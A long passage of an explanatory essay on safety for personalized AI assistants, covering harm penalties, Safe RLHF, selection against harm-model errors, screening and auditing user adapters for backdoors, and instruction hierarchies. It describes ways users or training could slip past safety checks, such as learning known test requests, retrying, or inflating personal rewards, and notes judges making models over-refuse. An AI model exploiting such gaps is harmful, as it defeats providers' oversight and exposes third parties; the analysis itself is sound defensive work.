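With ν = 5, the harmful answer scores 10 − 5 = 5, which is still higher than the refusal's 2. The penalty has to exceed 8 to change the outcome for Marta, and another user might need a larger one. Lin and Brown (2026) prove more generally, in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, that if personal rewards lie between −R and R at each step, a penalty above 2LR ensures that every safe sequence of L steps outranks every unsafe one for every user. A single response counts as one step, so rewards between −10 and 10 need a penalty above 20.

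A harm penalty too small to make the refusal score higher than the harmful answer still helps somewhat in training. With a KL penalty of strength 1, training on Marta's reward alone would multiply the odds of the harmful answer against the refusal by e⁸, or about 3,000. Subtracting a harm penalty of 5 cuts that factor to e³, or about 20. But if the provider draws several responses and returns the one with the highest score, the harm penalty of 5 makes no difference, because the harmful answer still scores higher than the refusal.

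A threshold removes the trade-off. The provider discards every response with a harm score above τ, then picks the remaining one with the highest personal reward. With τ = 0.5, the provider picks the refusal, and would do so even if Marta's model scored the harmful answer at 10,000. If no response passes, the provider returns a standard refusal. The drawback is that the cutoff is abrupt. The provider discards a useful response with a harm score of 0.51, however much the user would have liked it, but applies no penalty to one at 0.49.

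The other common choice is to maximize the average personal reward while keeping the average harm score at or below a limit d. Like a penalty, this allows some harm, but the provider sets the permitted amount instead of guessing a penalty weight.

### How Safe RLHF adjusts the penalty

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) brought this kind of constrained training to language models in *Safe RLHF*. They asked crowdworkers to judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so a thorough answer to a harmful question could rank high on helpfulness and low on harmlessness. Workers also labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a harm model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The harm model scores harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

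Their ideal constraint was a threshold, with every possible response scoring zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, since it only makes responses more or less likely, so they limited the average instead. In the form printed in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025), training works with

L(θ, λ) = average of [ r(x, y) − λ (h(x, y) − d) ]

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a penalty weight that changes as training goes on. The model's weights θ move to raise L, while λ rises when harm is over the limit and falls when it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to models that also take images, gives the update as

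ln λ_new = ln λ + αλ(H − d)

where H is a running average of the harm scores and α sets the step size. If λ = 1, α = 0.1 and harm is 2 points over the limit, ln λ rises by 0.2 and λ becomes 1.22. If harm is 2 points under, λ drops to 0.82, which leaves more room for helpfulness.

Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, a Llama model trained on the Alpaca instructions, through three rounds of training. Human raters judged that the share of harmful responses fell from 53.08% to 2.45% and that the final model was much more helpful. The researchers also compared their adjustable multiplier with seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100. Very low and very high weights improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and weights of 1 and 2 still did worse than the adjustable multiplier. The choice between fixed and adjustable penalties remains open, since *Certifiable Safe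 RLHF* returns to a fixed one.

Safe RLHF used one reward model for everybody. With personal rewards, the provider would need a separate multiplier for each user, because the λ that keeps Marta's model within the harm limit may be far too weak or too strong for someone else's. It would also have to train each user's version until the multiplier settled. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) avoids retraining by keeping the base model frozen and balancing reward against harm during generation. This would suit a provider that stores a reward model for each user but no adapters.

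### What an average limit lets through

Suppose the limit is an average harm score of zero. A model that gives 999 responses scoring −1 and one scoring 500 averages about −0.5, so it passes comfortably. Negative scores make this problem worse because each very safe answer about cooking lowers the average, which can offset a dangerous answer's high score.

Training will also tend to permit harm where it adds the most reward per unit of harm. Suppose an insulting joke adds 2 to the user's reward and 1 to harm, while a detailed plan for fraud adds 30 to the reward and 10 to harm. The plan adds 3 points of reward per unit of harm and the joke adds 2, so the way to get the most reward within the limit is to permit the plan before the joke. If a personal reward model greatly overestimates the reward for harmful responses on one subject, much of the permitted harm would be on that subject.

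Each user also needs a separate limit on harmful responses. If a provider only limits them to 1% of all responses across 1,000 equally active users, ten of those users could have assistants that answer every request harmfully.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) objects that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets its limit, and proposes constraints that hold with high confidence. But even high confidence that the average harm is low doesn't rule out rare severe cases. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of harm scores. A simpler alternative is to limit the average harm score of the worst 1% of responses. In the example above, the ten worst responses average 49.1, so the model would fail.

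### Putting personal rewards on a common scale

Tomas, another imaginary user, has the same tastes as Marta, but his reward model gives the harmful answer 1 and the refusal 0.2. A penalty of 5 lowers the harmful answer to −4, well below the refusal. The same penalty failed for Marta only because her scores are ten times as large.

Differences like this are likely because the Bradley–Terry formula ties the size of the rewards to how consistently a person chooses. If someone always picks the shorter answer, multiplying all the rewards by ten makes each of those choices more probable, so the rewards keep growing for as long as training continues. Someone who chooses less consistently ends up with smaller rewards. A user could exploit this by rating with perfect consistency until the personal reward outweighs any fixed penalty.

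The provider can rescale each user's rewards by subtracting that user's mean and dividing by their standard deviation. For the two responses here, Marta's mean is 6 and her standard deviation is 4, so her scores of 10 and 2 become 1 and −1. Tomas's scores also become 1 and −1, so any penalty above 2 works for both users.

*SafeCRS* (2026), which trains a film recommender to respect what each viewer wants to avoid, rescales each kind of reward separately before adding them up. *AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) rescales helpfulness within each group of responses to the same request and replaces scores below the group's average with zero. It counts helpfulness only on harmless requests and rewards the model for refusing harmful ones. If personal rewards were treated the same way, Marta's taste would not affect the response to a request for help with fraud, provided the system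 had recognized the request as harmful. AlphaAlign gets the harmful or harmless label from its training data, and a labeller might mislabel a request like Marta's insurance request.

Rescaling within a group can exaggerate trivial differences. If the user's model scores two responses 2.0 and 2.1, those scores also become −1 and 1. Rescaling against a fixed collection of responses avoids this, but an unusual harmful answer may then score far above anything in the collection. To prevent that, the provider can cap the rescaled rewards, say between −2 and 2. A penalty above 4 then always puts the safe response first under Lin and Brown's rule, if the harm model gives the harmful one its full score of 1.

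A threshold needs none of this because it doesn't compare rewards with harm scores. Its weakness is that the harm model can mistakenly let harmful responses through.

### Selecting for the harm model's mistakes

Suppose that 5% of the base model's responses to some kind of request are harmful, and the harm model misses 2% of those. Then 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1% of responses to that kind of request are harmful but still pass the threshold.

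Now the provider draws 16 responses, discards the ones the harm model flags, and returns the user's favourite. If the personal reward has nothing to do with harm, the rate stays at about 0.1%. But if Marta's model scores every harmful answer above every harmless one, a single missed answer among the 16 is enough. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%

With 64 draws it would be 6.2%. The harm model is just as accurate as before, but the selection looks through more responses and picks out the model's mistakes.

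The real error rate may well be higher than 2%. Dai and colleagues' harm model classified 95.62% of responses correctly in the first round but 84.54% in the second, after the researchers had begun adding prompts written to expose failures. If a harm model missed 14% of harmful responses, a single draw would let harm through 0.7% of the time and the favourite of 16 would do so up to 10.6% of the time. (Accuracy also counts false alarms, so the true miss rate could be higher or lower than that.)

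These figures assume that the misses are independent, which is unlikely when all the candidates answer the same request. If the harm model instead misses every harmful answer to 2% of requests and none to the others, the overall rate for 16 draws is about 1.1%, but the rate on the requests it misses is 56%. A determined user who finds one of those requests can keep using it.

Training can favor high-reward responses even more strongly than choosing among 16 samples does. Suppose harmful answers that the harm model misses make up 0.1% of the responses that pass the threshold, and Marta's reward model scores them 10 and the rest 2. With a KL penalty of strength 1, the factor of about 3,000 from before raises their share to about 75%. So a threshold that works well on the base model's responses can fail badly once a model is trained against it.

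The provider can reduce the selection pressure by giving up a little personalization. If it chooses at random among Marta's eight favourites instead of always returning the top one, the 1.6% falls to about 0.2%. It can also require two harm models to approve each response, which helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Another option is to collect the responses that score highest under personal rewards, have people check them, and retrain the harm model on the failures. Dai and colleagues did something similar between rounds, but personal rewards would make this more work, since each user's reward model may reward a different mistake.

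### Tests of shared harm scores

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) handles user preferences and safety separately, as a personalization provider might. Its method learns from what users respond well to, while a separate safety reward model learns from expert labels on harmful prompts and responses, so user feedback doesn't define what is unsafe. But the method trains one model for everyone, so it doesn't test what happens when one person's reward conflicts with a shared limit.

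*Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (Jiang, Khodabande et al., 2026) presents a harm model whose rules the provider can rewrite without retraining it. The Configurable Safety Reward Model takes a list of forbidden categories, each described in plain language, and scores a response from 0 to 1 for safety under those rules. To train it to follow the rules it is given, the researchers took real conversations and changed the rules that applied to them, either by adding categories that made a response unsafe or by writing stricter and looser versions of the same category. They kept a strict–loose pair only if a statistical test supported the order of strictness. They checked 100 pairs by hand and agreed with the order in 85.

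On 200 test prompts with unfamiliar rules, the model's F1 score, which falls with both missed violations and false alarms, was 0.946, while the best competitor scored 0.869. On a second test with longer rulebooks, the model's lead was much smaller, at 0.758 against 0.734 for the ordinary Llama model it was built from.

Jiang and colleagues then used the scores to train a Mistral model, multiplying safety by helpfulness. Multiplication behaves more like a penalty than a threshold. If a harmful answer has a helpfulness of 10 and a refusal has 2, the harmful answer scores higher overall unless its safety score is less than a fifth of the refusal's. Multiplication also fails when helpfulness is negative, because a lower safety score then raises the product.

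In five settings, including a film studio and a prosecutor's office, their configurable model gave the best combination of safety and helpfulness under online reinforcement learning. However, using the ordinary Llama model as the safety judge gave the safest results in all five. Average safety was 0.81 with the configurable model and 0.90 with the Llama model, while average helpfulness was 4.80 and 3.61, respectively. The Llama judge probably made the trained models refuse too much. Still, if a safety limit is meant to hold for every user, more helpfulness doesn't make up for harm, so the combined score isn't the right measure for a safety constraint.

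These experiments used organizations' rules and the same helpfulness score for everyone. Jiang and colleagues also say they didn't study whether a model could learn to exploit the safety score. Such exploitation is the main danger when the other half of the reward comes from one person's ratings.

Lin and Brown come closer to combining individual rewards with a shared constraint. In their setup, each simulated user's reward is a personal part plus a large penalty for unsafe actions that all users share. Most of the tests involve simulated robots, whose users want different speeds or destinations but agree on speed limits and no-go areas. These are the averages over six environments, with task reward relative to a method that knew the true safety rule and violations relative to training on the task alone:

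| What training maximized | Task reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward alone | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Task reward plus a safety reward learned from safety judgements only | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Equal mix of task reward and a reward learned from users' overall preferences | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Task reward, using only behaviours learned from users' preferences | 0.92–0.93 | 0.02–0.03 |

The method in the second row is the closest to a shared harm model, and it performed best. Learning safety from overall preferences worked less well because the learned reward also captured the users' goals. When one group of users supplied ten times as much data as the others, weighting that reward heavily kept the robots safe but served mainly the majority's goals, while weighting it lightly left many violations. This supports Dai and colleagues' decision to collect safety judgements separately.

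The last row is Lin and Brown's own method. It first learns a range of behaviours that different users like, all of which avoid unsafe actions, and then chooses only among those behaviours for a new task. This resembles a threshold more than a penalty, because even a high reward on the new task cannot lead the method to choose an unsafe action.

Their one language test was very small. A model chose between prepared responses to a single query, and two simulated users supplied the preferences. Training on the task alone gave a harm cost of 0.24, and putting a weight of 0.25 on the learned reward lowered it only to 0.22. Their method brought it to zero, but the task reward fell from 0.95 to 0.75, a large loss in such a simple setting.

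None of these experiments trains a language model on a real person's reward under a shared limit. Cai and colleagues suggest adding a shared safety model only as a possible direction. They tested how well their rewards predict choices, but did not use the rewards to train a model or select its responses.

### Whose judgement the harm model carries

The strongest reason for a shared limit is that much of the harm falls on other people. Marta's insurer doesn't rate the assistant's responses, and her satisfaction with a well-worded false claim is no evidence that the assistant should write it. A model also can't learn much about rare dangers from a few conversations, whereas a shared harm model can learn from thousands of labelled examples, and the provider can correct it once for everyone.

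The objection to a single harm model is that it presents one group's judgement as everyone's. Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers agreed with each other about safety only 66.53% of the time, even with written guidelines. If 60% of raters find a response harmful and 40% don't, a model trained on the majority label will block it for everyone.

In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) similarly criticize single reward models in general, but allow that people may agree enough about safety for one model to work there. They propose keeping a small set of reward models, so that if 40% of people prefer one response to another, models with 40% of the total weight score it higher. They also prove that a provider can drop the models whose rankings differ most from the population's and still match the split of opinion fairly closely.

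Dropping extreme reward models instead of using a harm model would miss Marta's. Her model matches most people's preferences on nearly everything and goes wrong on a few rare requests, so its overall rate of disagreement is low. The model of someone with unusual but harmless tastes is more likely to be dropped.

People differ in their legitimate needs as well as their opinions. *Palette* (2026) distinguishes between requests that a user's profession makes legitimate, even though general rules forbid them, and requests outside that user's legitimate scope. An insurance investigator may need realistic examples of false claims to train new staff, and one fixed threshold will either block the investigator or help Marta. *Palette* also covers generally harmless requests that conflict with a user's requirements. For example, someone trying to stop gambling might want an assistant that never discusses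 betting odds.

Jiang and colleagues' configurable reward model shows how a provider could write such exceptions and what could go wrong. In one test, the model flagged 84.3% of responses that broke a given rule. Deleting the rule lowered this rate by only 12.5 percentage points, so the model still flagged most of these responses without a written rule. Replacing the rule with one that explicitly allowed the content lowered the rate by 70.8 points, which shows that one permissive sentence can remove most of the protection in its category.

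A provider can safely let every user add restrictions, since these only reduce the set of allowed responses. To loosen a rule, the provider needs evidence from outside the user's ratings and conversations. For example, anyone can tell an assistant that they investigate fraud, so a fraud investigator's employer could confirm the job when it sets up the account.

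## Checking each adapted model before release

Even if every adapter goes through the same safeguards, some will be less safe than others because each is trained on different data. A provider can look for these before release by screening the training data, inspecting the weight change that training produced, and comparing how the base model and the adapted model respond to the same harmful and harmless requests. It then releases, repairs or rejects the adapter. A rejection would not disrupt Marta much, since she could keep last month's adapter or go back to the base model with her stored notes.

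### Screening the training data

A content filter can remove openly harmful examples, but *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* notes that harmless examples that weaken refusals can pass through it. Filters also reject legitimate data. In *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, Ayala (2025) asked for help after Microsoft's filter rejected a training file because it had labelled 70 items as violence. Ayala's organization needed those items to train a classifier. A filter could also reject Marta's emails about a burglary.

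Newer screens estimate how a training example would change the model. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas et al., 2026) scores each example by how well its gradient lines up with the gradients of unsafe responses. Suppose an unsafe response in the earlier two-weight model has the gradient (0.6, 0.8). An email with the gradient (2, 1) again has an overlap of 2, so a small training step on it makes the unsafe response more likely. An email with the gradient (2, −1.5) has no overlap, so a small step on it would hardly affect that response.

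Reddy and colleagues computed gradients only in the model's last four blocks of layers, which let them process 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight H100 processors. They removed the highest-scoring 20% of Tulu 3, a public training set, and trained Qwen, Llama and Olmo models on the rest. This reduced the success of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22% and worked better than having a language model pick out the bad examples. The models kept most of their abilities.

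At that speed, scoring 300 emails from each of a million users would take the same machine about 13 days. But removing the top-ranked 20% of each user's emails would remove 60 of Marta's 300 even if nothing was wrong with any of them, and the model would lose some of her style. Using the same fixed score cutoff for all users would avoid this. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) and *DataShield* (2026) need less computation because they score examples by the model's activations, without gradients.

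The scores are far from perfect. When Reddy and colleagues compared insecure code with matching secure code, a random insecure example outscored a random secure one 86.5% of the time on a Mistral model but only 60.4% of the time on a Qwen model. Chance would be 50%. Guo, Chen and colleagues tried to select the least damaging examples, but much of the damage remained, so a provider still has to check the adapted model.

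### Inspecting the weight change

An adapter's product ABᵀ is exactly what training changed, so a provider can examine that change without running the model. *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues, 2026) calculates five statistics for each of four kinds of weight matrix, then trains a simple classifier on these 20 numbers to tell ordinary adapters from ones with a planted backdoor. The classifier correctly labeled every new adapter it was tested on, across three families of small models (two to three billion weights).

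This kind of check takes very little compute. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that computing a similar statistic takes less than a second per adapter on one processor thread. At that rate, checking a million adapters would take at most 278 hours on one thread, or under three hours on 100.

Both papers are about detecting deliberately planted backdoors. An adapter that lost its refusals by accident may not show the same signature in its weights, and Ponkshe and colleagues found that useful and harmful updates were spread over the weights in much the same way. An unusual weight change is therefore a reason to test an adapter more thoroughly, but a normal one is weak evidence that the adapter is safe.

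### Comparing the adapted model with its base

It makes more sense to test whether adaptation made a model worse at refusing harmful requests than to require it to refuse every one, because many base models would fail that requirement themselves. The released Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, answered 6.2% of the harmful requests in one set, so its chance of refusing 300 similar requests in a row is about one in 200 million.

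Suppose the provider sends the same 300 harmful requests to both models, with these results:

| | Adapted model refuses | Adapted model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model refuses | 265 | 16 |
| Base model answers | 4 | 15 |

The base model answered 19 requests and the adapted model answered 31. Based on those totals alone, a rise this large would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Comparing the two models request by request is more informative. The result changed on only 20 requests, and 16 of those changes were for the worse. If training had made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and 16 or more of the 20 would be for the worse only 0.6% of the time.

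Part of any difference in safety scores comes from randomness, because a model can refuse a request once and answer it the next time. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes 150 fine-tuned checkpoints made to test whether safety scores repeat across new samples, random seeds and extra passes through the data. If an adapted model answers a request it should refuse one time in 20, a single trial has a 5% chance of catching the failure, and ten trials have about a 40% chance.

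The provider should run the same comparison on harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch an adapter that makes the model refuse to help with Marta's real leak. It should also test the system as she will use it, because an adapter that passes by itself may fail once the system adds her memories to the prompt or picks whichever of 16 responses her reward model scores highest.

### What a clean test establishes

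If an adapted model answers a fraction p of some kind of harmful request, the chance that it refuses all 300 independent test requests of that kind is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.99%, so a test with no failures gives the provider a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate. An adapter whose true failure rate is 1% still has about a one-in-twenty chance of passing, and roughly 49,000 out of a million such adapters would pass.

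The prompts also have to be independent. If the 300 are rewordings of ten basic requests, the test may be little more informative than one with ten prompts, for which the bound is 26%. Splitting the results by subject also loosens the bound. The 330 requests that Qi and colleagues used cover 11 categories with 30 each, so a clean result within one category gives a bound of only 9.5%. All of these bounds hold only if the judge scores the responses correctly.

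Testing a model on three hundred blunt requests for help with crimes puts no bound on how often it will fail on other kinds of request, such as a polite letter to an insurer, a request in another language or the twentieth message of a conversation. Training data that looks harmless can also produce harmful behaviour that standard tests miss.

### Automated audits

An auditor that reads the training data can choose tests to suit it. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from Anthropic, as the auditor. The auditor could read training examples, question the base and fine-tuned models, and run Qi and colleagues' 330 requests, either as written or adapted to what it found in the data. It then rated the risk from 0 to 10.

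They tried it on eight models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave and five trained on harmless data, auditing each model 20 times with each set of tools. These are the shares of audits of the eight harmful models that raised an alarm, at three false-alarm rates:

| Tools | 0% false alarms | 1% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard requests only | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data only | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
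| Training data and questions to both models | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| The same, plus adapted requests | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus data summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |
| Ten audits with training data and questions, then an eleventh that reviews them | 49.4% | 50.7% | 55.8% |

The standard requests did poorly on their own. When the auditor could also read the training data and question both models, it detected 35.6% of harmful cases with the standard requests and 47.7% with adapted requests, at a 1% false-alarm rate. At a 5% false-alarm rate, adapting the requests made almost no difference. Reviewing ten audits together also helped a lot, mainly by removing false alarms. Still, the best setting missed more than 40% of harmful cases at a 1% false-alarm rate.

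That 1% is one alarm in 100 audits of five harmless models. Even zero alarms in 100 independent audits would be consistent with a true rate of 3%, and repeated audits of one model aren't independent. Some of the alarms may also have been correct. One harmless dataset was in Kashmiri, and the model trained on it sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests. Egler and colleagues counted an alarm on this model as an error because nobody had meant to weaken it, but Marta's provider would want to know about such damage. A capable auditor can also sometimes cause a false alarm by getting an ordinary model to give a harmful answer and then blaming the fine-tuning.

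Detection rates may not carry over to models trained in other ways. *AuditBench* (Conmy, 2026) describes 56 models with implanted hidden behaviours and reports that an auditing agent's success varied greatly with the training technique. The most effective tools used other models to generate diverse prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves didn't help the agent.

An audit using only the training data and questions cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning. Training a personal adapter for 900 steps would take under six minutes at the 0.37 seconds per step measured in the Vaccine experiments, so a $1 audit could easily cost more than the training. The auditor would also have to read Marta's emails.

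### What providers do now

OpenAI checks every fine-tuned model, according to its *Safety checks*. Its *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a test of the finished model in 13 categories, including illicit advice, self-harm and harassment, each with its own pass threshold. If too many responses in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model and tells the customer which categories failed. It also advises customers to run their own evaluations.

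However, OpenAI is closing the service. It stopped accepting organizations new to fine-tuning on 7 May 2026 and inactive ones on 2 July, and customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two checks. Before training, Microsoft screens the training data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm, and cancels the job if it finds too much. After training, it simulates conversations with the model and blocks deployment if harmful responses exceed an acceptable rate. Customers can't change the thresholds. Microsoft's *safety evaluations transparency note* describes a tool for customers who want to test their own applications, in which one GPT-4o model writes adversarial prompts and another labels the responses by risk.

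Neither company's guide gives the thresholds or error rates, so an outsider can't calculate how many unsafe models pass. The results can also be unstable. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a dataset that had passed the check later failed with the same seed and settings. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to stop this from happening again. A provider can guard against such shifts by keeping a few adapters with known results and running them through every new version of the test.

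### Testing a million adapters

Suppose a provider has a million adapters, 1% of them unsafe, and a full test that detects 95% of unsafe adapters and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. The test catches 9,500 of the 10,000 unsafe adapters and misses 500. It also flags 19,800 of the 990,000 safe ones, so about two-thirds of all flagged adapters are safe. If only 0.1% were unsafe, more than 95% of flagged adapters would be safe.

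Full tests also take a lot of computation. With 300 harmful and 300 harmless requests, a million adapters would have to generate 600 million responses, or ten times as many with repeated trials. A cheap first screen can reduce this. Say the provider sends each adapter 30 harmful requests and flags any that answers even one. An unsafe adapter that answers 12% of such requests gets flagged 98% of the time (1 − 0.88³⁰), and a safe one that answers 0.35% gets flagged 10% of the time. The provider then runs the full test only on the flagged adapters:

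| Procedure | Full tests or audits | Unsafe, caught | Unsafe, missed | Safe, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test for every adapter | 1,000,000 | 9,500 | 500 | 19,800 |
| 30 requests, then full test | 108,800 | 9,310 | 690 | 1,980 |
| Best automated audit for every adapter | 1,000,000 | 5,620 | 4,380 | 9,900 |

The two-step procedure misses 190 more unsafe adapters but requires 89% fewer full tests and produces 90% fewer false alarms. It leaves 11,290 flagged adapters, few enough for automated repair or for people to review the hardest cases. The third row uses Egler and colleagues' rates for deliberately harmful training. Egler and colleagues give no detection rate for refusals lost by accident, and they describe such subtle damage as a remaining challenge.

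These numbers assume that the two steps make unrelated mistakes. In practice, a safe adapter that fails the screen is probably more likely than average to fail the full test too. The screen also often misses mild damage, because it would flag only 45% of adapters that answer 2% of harmful requests. Adding the weight statistics and data scores to the first step would help if they catch unsafe adapters that the screen misses. The provider should also fully test a random sample of the adapters that pass the screen, because otherwise it would not know how many unsafe ones get through. In this example, a sample of 10,000 would contain about two unsafe adapters.

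### When to test again

Providers should retest an adapter after every update, including a repair, and use new requests each time. A provider that keeps repairing an adapter until it passes the same 300 requests may end up with one that passes only those. Changing the base model, the standing instructions in the prompt or the memory system can also change what the model refuses, even if the adapter stays the same. An adapter usually has to be retrained for a new base model anyway. OpenAI retires fine-tuned models along with their base model, and advises customers to compare the old and new models on representative requests before switching.

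Each comparison should use the original base model as its baseline, as a drift limit does, so that small monthly losses can't add up unnoticed. With monthly testing and a 2% false alarm rate per test, about 22% of safe adapters would fail at least once in a year if the errors were independent, compared with about 2.4% under the two-step procedure. A small update may need only the first screen, provided the full test follows at regular intervals or whenever the total drift from the base model passes a set limit.

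### Secret tests and monitoring after release

A user who knows the test requests can include refusals to them in the training data and weaken the model's safety on other requests. Keeping the test requests secret prevents this, and drawing new ones from a large pool for each check makes them harder to learn through repeated attempts. A small fixed set is still useful for comparing results over time.

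Secrecy doesn't stop a user from trying again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of passing the check, at least one of 20 attempts would pass 64% of the time. The provider should limit retries and take a user's earlier failures into account. Telling customers which categories failed, as OpenAI and Microsoft do, helps honest customers fix their data but also shows a determined user which categories to focus on. Marta doesn't need that detail, since she never sees her adapter.

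Monitoring can find failures too rare to show up in a test of practical size. If adapted models answer one in 10,000 harmful requests of some kind, a test with 300 such requests has a 3% chance of revealing the problem. A million users who each send one such request a month would produce about 100 failures a month, although monitoring may find them only after the harm has happened. According to Microsoft's *data privacy*, the company samples prompts and responses when its systems detect signs of abuse. Automated systems review the samples first, then people do if necessary. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes an automated system in which nobody reads users' text.

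The weight change can also guide monitoring. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) take the strongest directions of the change and record how closely a model's activations align with each one in ordinary use. They then flag any input whose activations fall outside the recorded range. Across nine setups with planted backdoors, this method caught 93% to 100% of the triggered responses with under 1% false alarms. On three models trained to forget certain topics, it detected 36% to 95% of questions about those topics.

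Recording the normal ranges for a personal adapter could take a lot of computation. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low along a given direction is about 2/n, so with t directions the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A rank-8 adapter with 64 updates has 512 directions, and guaranteeing a rate of at most 1% would take about 102,400 inputs. The actual rate may be lower than this bound, but Marta won't send nearly that many inputs, so the provider would have to run a large set of public conversations through her adapter and repeat this every time it updates the adapter.

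When monitoring reveals a failure, the provider can add similar requests to its tests and rerun the tests on the adapters already in use. To find which adapters have changed, it needs to compare the new results with the earlier responses, or at least the earlier scores. Microsoft keeps only the verdict, deployable or not deployable, which protects customers' privacy but prevents this comparison.

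## Giving custom instructions, personas and memories only user-level authority

Marta's provider can test her adapter after every update, but it can't test every possible prompt in advance. The text in her prompt may change with every request, because the system keeps saving memories and choosing which ones to include. But the provider can train the base model to give text authority based on who wrote it, so that nothing in Marta's settings or memories overrides the provider's rules.

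### Levels of authority

OpenAI (2025) set out such a ranking in the October 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. A "developer" here is a company that builds an application on the model.

| Level | Source of the text | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules in the Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its system messages | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages |
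| Developer | The company running the application | Root and system rules |
| User | The person using the application | Any level above |
| Guideline | Defaults, such as avoiding swearing | Any level above, even by implication |
| No authority | Tool output, quoted text, the model's own earlier messages | Doesn't count as an instruction unless a higher level gives it authority |

The model should gather every instruction that might apply, then drop any that conflicts with the wording or intent of a higher-level one or that a later message at the same level replaces. In OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a hard rule forbids helping a user build a bomb, but a user who asks to be roasted should generally get a roast because the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request.

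OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The blogger thezvi compared the two editions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the chain of command was fundamentally unchanged and the red lines (OpenAI's firmest commitments) were the same.

One of those commitments is that customization and personalization in OpenAI's consumer products should never override anything above the guideline level. Read literally, this gives Marta's saved settings less power than a message she types, because only the message can explicitly override a user-level default.

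Memories carry less authority than explicit instructions. Conversation history can implicitly override a guideline, so a model that remembers a user's preference for blunt answers may drop its usual politeness. But the model can override a user-level default only if the user explicitly tells it to, so a guess based on old conversations isn't enough.

A persona has the authority of whoever requested it. If a tutoring company tells the model to act as a maths tutor, that is a developer instruction, and a pupil can't cancel it by demanding the solution. Marta's request for a pirate persona is a user instruction, which overrides the guideline against swearing but, like the tutoring company's instruction, doesn't change a root rule.

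Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the October 2026 edition added a section on using context, memory and personalization proportionately. For example, when comparing job offers, the model may consider that the person earlier mentioned preferring predictable hours, as long as it shows this assumption and lets them correct it.

Anthropic uses a similar order in the constitution for its Claude models, which it published in January 2026. Anthropic sets the outer limits, companies that build on Claude adjust its behaviour within them, and users adjust it within what those companies allow. A company can give Claude a persona but can't use it to remove Claude's principles. Claude should treat instructions in documents and tool results as information rather than as orders to follow. Under this scheme, Marta's custom instructions would have only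 a user's authority.

thezvi contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. The difference could matter for memories, because a rule for settling conflicts between instructions does nothing when a memory contains no instruction.

### Training a model to follow the ranking

A language model receives its whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, with markers showing where each message begins and its role. This format doesn't force the model to give one message more weight than another. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao et al., 2024) proposed a way to teach models to do so, using GPT-3.5 Turbo.

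They generated training examples automatically. In some, the lower-level text was compatible with the higher-level rules. They split a request into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to respond as if it had received the request whole. In others, the lower-level text conflicted with the rules, and they trained the model to respond as if it had never seen that text. If s is the higher-level text, u the legitimate request and m the conflicting text, training on such an example raises

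log π_θ(y | s, u, m)

where y is a good response to s and u alone. The trained model also resisted kinds of attack that were missing from its training data, although it refused some harmless requests as well.

Memories need a more careful training target. The model should use the memory of Marta's leak when she asks about a real claim, but that memory shouldn't affect its response when she asks for help with a false one. The training data would need both requests, with the same memory in the prompt. If the data included only requests about false claims, the model might learn to ignore memories altogether.

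OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the October 2026 edition of the Model Spec and that it was exploring new training methods, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Guo and Wolfe (2026) had presented tests of how well models follow the document in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* that March.

### One memory from writing to use

Suppose Marta writes in March that her kitchen ceiling is leaking again and that she is claiming on her insurance. She asks for the wording only, without warnings. A memory system then decides what to keep. Mem0, one of the systems in the intent legitimation study, extracts the important facts from a conversation and then adds, updates or deletes entries in a database. The new entry might be:

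*Marta's kitchen ceiling leaks. She is making an insurance claim and wants wording without warnings.*

Marta asked for no warnings in one letter. The entry records her request accurately but leaves out that limit, so it reads like a standing preference.

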